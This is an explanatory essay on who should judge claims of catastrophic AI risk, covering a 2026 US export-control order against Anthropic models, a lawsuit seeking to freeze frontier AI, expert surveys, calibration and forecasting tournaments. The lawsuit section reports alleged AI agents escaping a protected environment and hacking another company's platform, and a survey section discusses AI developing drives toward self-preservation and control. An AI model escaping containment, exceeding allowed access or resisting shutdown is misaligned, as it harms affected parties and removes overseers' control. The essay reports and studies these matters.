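# Choosing who judges claims of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

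## What is being judged, and why the choice of judge matters

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build these systems, the governments that oversee them and the campaigners who oppose them disagree about whether the systems could cause mass death or comparable harm. A catastrophic risk claim is a statement that an AI system, or AI development in general, does or does not carry a meaningful chance of such harm. A judge is anyone whose assessment of the claim somebody asks for and counts, whether an expert, a forecaster, a reviewer or an ordinary citizen. Nobody can settle most of these claims by experiment, so much depends on who the judges are and how they were chosen. In 2026 a government department and then a court faced decisions of this kind.

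### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, warned the White House that users could get round Fable's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, describe a day of tense calls in which officials, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House cyber director, tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which it did not do. On the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model without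 a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick made the decision after a meeting of senior White House and Treasury officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

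The evidence is less clear. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear matches one of the two legal grounds that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found in the letter, an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence. The other was a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But Bloomberg (2026), which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Amazon's warning concerned a way past the safeguards, which is not in itself evidence that a foreign military was likely to use it. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House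 asked Commerce for the factual basis of the finding and an account of the technical evaluation.

Outside the letter, the two sides gave very different accounts of the same bypass, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had turned up a few minor software flaws which other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a further reason from a senior official, who said the company's response to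 the warning had damaged the government's trust. This loss of trust is a reason to doubt the company, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the model was.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he judged the safeguards adequate. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its count, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the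 Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department's testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had found inadequate. But this account comes from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a mild finding.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). A state trial judge would therefore decide the case under a California law against unfair business practices. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,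 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on incidents. It alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a protected environment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. It also lists other intrusions, including one into an Australian government healthcare database. Incidents like these are good evidence that developers lose control of their systems, but none came near mass death. Using them to show a risk of mass death requires an argument about what more capable systems would do.

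The plaintiffs support that argument with statements from the defendants. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who spoke of "civilization destruction". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In effect, the plaintiffs treat the companies' leaders as judges of the risk. This is partly reasonable, since people seldom exaggerate the dangers of their own product. But a firm selling AI may gain from making it sound powerful, companies use stock-market filings to list everything that could go wrong, and Amodei did not define the outcome to which he gave a 25% chance. The plaintiffs also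 had a strong incentive to pick the most alarming remarks, some of which are more than ten years old.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Separately, it reports that eight other states want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. If a court granted either request, someone would still have to choose the overseer or decide whether OpenAI's assurances were good enough.

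### Three questions that need different judges

Anyone who rules on a case like these has to answer three questions, usually in a single verdict:

- How likely is the harm?
- How strong is the evidence behind that estimate?
- How much risk is acceptable?

The first two are easy to run together. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and another has never left its wrapper. A sensible person gives both a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Ten heads in a row would barely move the estimate for the first coin and might well move it for the second. Estimates of AI catastrophe are mostly of the second sort, and this matters in practice, because weak evidence is a reason to go and collect more before doing anything irreversible. (It can equally be a reason to hold off releasing a model.)

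Answering both of these questions takes knowledge. To say whether the Fable bypass was dangerous, someone had to know what attackers can already do, run the same test on weaker models and compare the results. A minister or a trial judge can commission that work, but holding office doesn't make them good at doing it.

Technical skill does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people can agree that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and still disagree about releasing it, because they value the benefits differently or because the risk falls on people who will see none of those benefits. The decision needs a mandate, meaning authority that the people who bear the risk have given, directly or through elections and laws. Anthropic's main argument against the order was about acceptable risk. It said that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if applied to everyone,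 halt nearly all new releases. Even if that is right, an official could answer that releases ought to halt, and no laboratory test would show which of them was wrong. Anthropic conceded that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) lists the acceptable degree of imperfection among the questions that the episode left open.

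The division is imperfect. Someone has to decide which harms count before anyone can estimate their likelihood, and that decision depends partly on values. How much evidence to demand also depends on whether it would be worse to ban a safe model or release a dangerous one. Still, a body that says only that a risk is "low" may mean that the harm is improbable, that it has seen no good evidence of the harm, or that the benefits are worth the risk. Readers can't check the claim unless they know which of these it means.

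### Calibration and the Brier score

Judges of likelihood can at least build a track record, provided they state probabilities and it later becomes clear whether the events happened. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated judge rates at 20% will happen.

The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Suppose three of ten questions turn out "yes", and Ann gives all ten a 30% chance. She scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 on each "yes" and 0.3² = 0.09 on each "no", for an average of 0.21. Ben gives 80% to the three that happen and 10% to the other seven, so he scores 0.04 on each "yes" and 0.01 on each "no", for an average of 0.019. Ann is perfectly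 calibrated, but her forecasts are not much use because they don't show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". Ben is slightly miscalibrated because he was too cautious in both directions, but his Brier score is far better than Ann's.

A judge who wants a good Brier score should report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the judge says q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. The second term reflects luck, which no judge can remove. Luck mostly averages out over hundreds of questions, but it can determine the result on a single one.

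### Why one rare event cannot pick the better judge

In a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, one camp put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other put it at 0.12%. Suppose two judges make these forecasts and no catastrophe happens by 2100. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, the worried judge scores 0.04 and the sceptic scores 0.0000014. But if the true chance was 20%, there was still an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and the sceptic would get the better score despite underestimating the risk by a factor of more than 160.

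Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from a safe outcome. The sceptic gave that outcome a probability of 0.9988 and the worried judge gave it 0.80, so it multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25. An observer who began at even odds between the two should be only about 56% confident in the sceptic after more than seventy safe years. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take fourteen such periods in a row, all safe and independent of one another. If both judges spread their risk evenly over the years, which they need not do, a single safe year shifts the odds by about 0.3%.

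A catastrophe would be much more informative, shifting the odds towards the worried judge by a factor of about 167, but the answer would come too late to use. The difficulty is that there is only one event. If the same two judges gave the same probabilities for a hundred independent events, and none of them happened, the odds would shift towards the less worried judge by a factor of more than four billion.

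The usual workaround is to score people on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and to trust the better scorers on the long-range question too. Their skill may carry over, or forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened may take a different skill from forecasting elections or benchmark results. We can't find out which is true in time by waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens.

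### How the choice of judges can bend the answer

Without a usable score, people have to rely on how the judges became judges, and this can go wrong in at least two ways.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because those who judge differ systematically from those who could have judged. When the difference comes from people choosing whether to take part, for instance because they are worried or hopeful about AI, it is called self-selection. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 1%, so the median is 1%. If half of the worried group and a tenth of the rest reply to a survey sent to everyone, there are 100 answers of 20% and 80 of 1%. The median reply is then 20%, and the difference comes entirely from who replied. Self-selection can also begin years before any survey, since people who think AI will never amount to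 much are unlikely to make a career of studying its dangers.

A judge is captured when its findings bend towards the interests of those who appoint, pay, inform or later employ it. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. When the government lifted its controls, Anthropic promised its testers earlier access to new models, company engineers to work alongside them and a large allocation of computing power. This support should make the tests better, but it also leaves the testers dependent on the company whose product they are testing. Pressure can also come from those who appoint the judge. Lutnick answers to a president whose administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a disliked company. In explaining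 why the controls were lifted, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026), which could describe a technical finding or a political one.

### Ways of choosing judges

Governments, researchers and companies have tried a range of methods, and each is open to these distortions in its own way.

- In an expert survey, researchers put the same questions to many people who work in a field and count whoever replies.
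- In a forecasting tournament, organisers collect probabilities on many questions, score the ones that resolve, and often recruit superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions.
- With opposed teams, organisers bring together people who disagree and have them look for whatever would settle the disagreement.
- In structured expert elicitation, a facilitator follows a fixed procedure to draw probabilities from experts and combine them, sometimes giving more weight to those who did better on test questions.
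- For an appointed scientific panel, governments or international bodies name the members, who then assess the published evidence together.
- In a company-engaged review, the developer invites an outside organisation to examine its models or its safety claims and decides how much the reviewers may see.
- In sortition, organisers draw citizens by lottery, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population, which gives its members some claim to speak for the public on how much risk is acceptable.

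## Surveys of AI experts: who is asked and who answers

Two steps determine who serves as a judge in an expert survey. The organisers draw up a sampling frame, the list of people they might ask, and then the people they ask decide whether to answer. Either step can introduce selection effects. Three surveys from between 2023 and 2026 drew on very different groups, and their headline figures range from 5% to 25%.

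### Authors at AI conferences

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the latest published; in October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon". Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for everyone who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. They paid respondents $50 because a paid pilot group had replied at a much higher rate than an unpaid one.

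The researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%, and their mean estimate was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

The wording of the question affected the answers. Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The median was 10% for the version about the same outcome arising specifically from humans' inability to control AI, higher than for the outcome from AI in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way AI could bring about the outcome and can't be likelier than all the ways together. The answers about timing were more inconsistent. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although occupations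 are more or less bundles of tasks.

In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question gave examples of rare events and asked for odds of "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents were confused in this way, because someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right, but it doesn't explain the 10% estimate for loss of control.

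Similar researchers have also given lower answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences, in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%. AI Impacts asked nearly the same question in 2023 and got a median of 5%.

### Specialists in AI risk

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and anonymous reasons and may then revise their own answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran one with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 and report it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

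The researchers recruited participants through four channels: a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals; nominations by participants; a public self-nomination form; and professional networks. They invited 826 people through the first two channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other respondents, roughly 110, came through the form or the networks, and no response rate can be calculated for them.

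Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Relevant jobs included posts at AI research labs, safety organisations, government AI agencies and think tanks. A machine-learning researcher who dismissed catastrophic risk could qualify by working at a lab, but most other routes favoured people who already worked on the subject.

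The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm by September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the mean estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the centralisation of power. Eighteen of the 24 risks were put at 10% or more. With "pragmatic" mitigations, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%, and no risk fell below 5%.

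These numbers are easy to misread. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction, and the probabilities can't be meaningfully added together because one disaster could count under several of the 24 headings. Each expert also rated only the risks within their own expertise, which Saeri and colleagues concede may be the risks that worry that expert most. They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. The short deadline is an advantage, because by late 2030 it should be fairly clear whether several of these catastrophes have happened, even if people disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

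### AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of work on extinction-level risks, polled its attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5%, the same as the median among the conference authors, to 95%.

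These people had passed through at least three filters, since they had made a career of existential risk, been invited by the organisers, and agreed to share their answers. The organisers acknowledged the bias. One critic added that the invitations favoured a particular cluster of views within the field, and that widely read memos circulated among attendees may have shaped some answers. The question also did not specify AI as the cause, and respondents disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

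| Survey | Who could take part | Response rate | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 15% | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI risk specialists, some self-nominated | 20% of those invited directly, unknown for the rest | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
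| Summit attendees, 2026 | Leaders in existential risk | Unknown | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |

### What uneven replies do to the result

Suppose organisers invite 1,000 experts to a survey, of whom 300 put the risk at 20% and 700 put it at 1%. The mean for the whole group is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%, and the median is 1%. If 30% of the more worried experts reply but only 10% of the others do, the organisers receive 90 answers of 20% and 70 answers of 1%. The survey mean is then (90 × 20% + 70 × 1%) / 160, or about 11.7%, and the median is 20%.

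If the organisers know both response rates, they can correct this completely by dividing each group's number of replies by its response rate. This recovers the original 300 worried experts (90 / 0.3) and 700 others (70 / 0.1). The weighted mean is 6.7% again, and the median is 1%.

Usually they don't know the rates, because they can't see what the 840 experts who didn't answer think. The true mean could be anywhere from 1.9%, if all of those experts would have answered 0%, to 85.9%, if all would have answered 100%. Assuming that everyone holds one of the two views in the example narrows the range to between 2.7% and 18.7%, which is still too wide to be much use. Even then, the median could be either 1% or 20%.

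In the example, the true median drops to 1% if worried experts are more than about 1.3 times (90/70) as likely to reply as the others. The same calculation applies to the AI Impacts survey, where 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would be a minority of the researchers contacted, and the true median would be below 5%. A difference of that size is quite possible, so relying on the 5% figure requires evidence about who did not reply.

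### Evidence on the people who did not reply

AI Impacts kept its survey invitation vague, describing the topic as the future of AI progress without mentioning risk. About 95% of those who started answering reached the end, so few people can have quit on reaching the extinction questions. Around 15% of those who opened the survey and looked at the questions left without answering any.

Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as researchers overall, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a similar pattern in the 2019 survey, whose respondents had less-cited work and were more often in academia than those who did not reply. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports small differences in citations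 and seniority in the first AI Impacts wave.

Weighting by these traits would not change the 2023 median much. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5%. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, so the shortage of replies from Asia probably lowered the estimate a little. But weighting by employer or region removes the bias only if respondents in each group hold roughly the same views as non-respondents, which nobody can check from their CVs.

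Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Campaigners are unlikely to be in that group, so they can't account for the headline figure. This is the best evidence against the most common complaint about the survey, but it is weaker evidence on whether the survey missed researchers who had considered the risk, dismissed it and ignored the invitation.

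The direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to follow up with some of them. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes one such attempt, from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. One keynote speaker had refused to take part, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and sent them personal emails pressing for a response, and three replied. All three expected human-level AI earlier than their group's mean, the opposite of what critics had feared, but three replies are too few to settle whether non-respondents in general did.

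The method could work well with more money. In the example of 1,000 experts, a quarter of those who didn't reply are worried. If everyone in a random sample of them answered, their answers would average about 5.75%. Combining that average with the original replies, weighted by the size of each group, gives 6.7%. AI Impacts has suggested a similar approach, paying some researchers far more than $50 and measuring how the answers change.

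### Optimists select themselves too

Worry can draw people into safety research and then into answering surveys about it. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, though only 10.3% of its respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Worry may have had a much larger effect on who attended a public event at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts was between 40% and 60% before the event. The wording and date also differed, but evidently an audience not made up of AI researchers can give very high estimates.

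Selection can also make a survey understate the risk. People who expect AI to go well have more reason to make a career of building it, and a salary or shares may make it harder for them to change their minds. Swapping the response rates in the worked example, so that 10% of the worried experts and 30% of the others reply, lowers the survey mean to 3.4%, about half the true figure.

A survey of conference authors is especially prone to selection bias because it leaves out people who avoided or left AI research for fear of where it was heading. Weighting the replies can't correct for their absence, because they were never on the invitation list.

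However, there is little evidence that money or optimism lowers the estimates. If either had a strong effect, researchers in industry should be less worried than academics, but their median estimates in the AI Impacts survey were the same. This is a weak test, since academics may also have company funding or hope for company jobs, and the people with the largest stakes may not publish papers.

Funders could also influence a survey. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of research has been easy to find, and that much of what it raised went to respondents to reduce bias. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis.

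### What separates the camps

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the causes of the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their knowledge of technical terms.

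The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two groups disagree more about whether AI will be a tool or an agent than about whether these risks deserve attention.

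Answers appeared to depend heavily on occupation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But the safety researchers' averages for all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which Field also attended and which funded his study.

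Respondents who knew more about AI safety ideas tended to be more concerned about the risks. One of the terms in Field's survey was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew the term fairly well or better, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term well, 15% thought that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

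Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. That may be right, but worried people coined much of this vocabulary, and someone who thinks the whole subject is misguided has little reason to learn it. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could similarly conclude that people worry because they don't know how the systems work.

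### Does study cause concern, or concern cause study?

In AI Impacts' data, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little. According to the 2024 preprint, 71% of the first group and 34% of the second also gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. The 71% figure is inconsistent with another table in the same paper, which puts the median for such outcomes at 5% in both groups. The gap between 9% and 5% is safer to rely on.

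Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about a risk reveals how serious it is or whether people think about it because it already frightens them. Even if thinking about the risk explained the entire gap, it would raise the median by only four percentage points, leaving most of the distance to the summit's 25% unexplained. Full-time study may have a larger effect than "a lot" of thought, and the questions and dates differed, but selection still seems likely to account for a good part of the summit figure.

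Field's survey included a small experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: three warnings about advanced technology and a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but too little to show that the texts had any effect. Just 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per text, and each read for a few minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result is evidence against the idea that sceptics need just one good article, but it is little guide to what a year of study would do.

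Researchers could collect better data without much difficulty by asking new doctoral students in machine learning for their estimates every year and tracking who moves into safety work. If concern leads people to study safety, the students who move will have been more worried than their classmates from the start. If studying safety makes people more concerned, they will have started out much like their classmates and diverged later. Safety fellowships with more qualified applicants than places could also fill some places by lottery, then compare the estimates of winners and losers a few years later. Since everyone in the lottery wanted to study the subject, any lasting difference would come from the fellowship.

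A change of mind after study would not prove that the new opinion was more accurate. A course might persuade its students by leaving out the best objections, whether it was written by worried people or by sceptics. A fair trial would assign some students to each kind of course and score both groups on questions about AI that resolve within a year or two. Organisers who can't wait for such results can record what people thought before they joined and balance the group by opinion, as some citizens' assemblies do with quotas on attitudes. They can also pay people from outside the field to study the question, as a 2022 forecasting tournament did with superforecasters, who took part alongside specialists.

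## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the panel that followed it

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers asked superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risk to work on the same questions, and offered them money for persuading one another. The organisers, who included the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, run the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful. Tournaments work best when organisers can score people quickly and often, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existential risk offers only slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for the long-range outcome.

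### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to Williams, who wrote up the findings on biological risk with the institute. (Some accounts swap the two numbers, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so there can't have been only 80.)

The organisers worked with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to recruit the superforecasters. Each superforecaster had either earned the label in a 2015 study or been a top performer in the company's later short-range tournaments. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the original superforecasters were the top 2% of entrants and that most of them stayed at that level. Across all entrants, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65, far too high for luck to explain.

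To find experts, the organisers advertised and wrote to academic departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk. About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. In an interview, Karger called the result a "convenience sample", meaning people who were available and interested, not a cross-section of any field (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

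The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone and gave reasons in writing.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that each contained both kinds of people, who then argued and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise one last time.

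Every participant had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Both definitions are narrower than the outcomes in the expert surveys, since neither covers a world in which most people survive but have permanently lost control to AI. The organisers kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the team discussions because they feared that participants might write down something dangerous.

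For the shorter-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest probabilities. That can't work for questions about 2100, because most of the participants will be dead by then. So the organisers also asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for getting close. A separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public gave this method some support. People trying to match superforecasters did about as well on short-range questions as people rewarded for being right, and both groups did better than people with no reward. But the method depends on the accuracy of the group being predicted, and nobody knows how accurate superforecasters are about extinction.

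The headline estimates are participants' own beliefs, for which they received no reward. The tournament rewarded persuasion with cash prizes for the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

### What the two groups concluded

The table gives each group's median estimates for 2100. The expert estimates for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each risk, while those for "any cause" come from all the experts.

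| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | about 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The row on natural causes counts against one simple explanation of the gap, that experts inflate every small probability. The two groups agreed where there were good data on how often something happens. They also agreed fairly well about how capable AI would become. The median expert expected "advanced AI", which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. They disagreed much more about what such systems would do to the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy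 would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a considered view that the world is fragile, or a belief that AI will make the other risks worse. The pattern could equally come from temperament, and he concedes that he can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

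Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This does not necessarily support the sceptics, because people often assume that others think as they do, and most answers were low. Someone with a low estimate would have scored well simply by guessing that everyone agreed.

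Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the chance that it enables a biological catastrophe, and uses the tournament as its "gold standard" for the size of that danger. Its results depend heavily on which of the two groups' forecasts it uses.

### How little four months of argument moved them

When participants first answered in private, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end of the tournament, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

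Even this modest movement may not reflect persuasion. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and dropout can shift a median even if nobody changes their mind. Karger accepts that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he thinks the people who left would probably not have changed their views much. He also suspects that news at the time caused some of the fall.

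*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially moved the other. Perfectly rational people who shared their evidence for four months should have ended up closer together. The paper's explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range, where nobody could check them, but not for the short range. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long range. That fits the explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than it was in 2022, since someone who believes that has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2024.

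The format was partly to blame too. Karger followed the discussions and found some excellent, but he thought others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In some exchanges, an expert would cite the estimates in a well-known book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would make no progress. In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants complained about slow written threads among a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One said feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Karger now thinks the organisers asked too many questions and should have structured the arguments more, as his colleagues did in a smaller 2023 study of opposed teams.

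### Who took part and who left

Around 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the tournament paper as quoted by readers beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers facing humanity. Attending a meetup is fairly weak evidence of involvement in the movement, and some experts might have gone because they were already studying these risks. Still, a random sample of AI researchers would surely include far fewer people with that background, and having so many in the group probably raised the experts' estimates.

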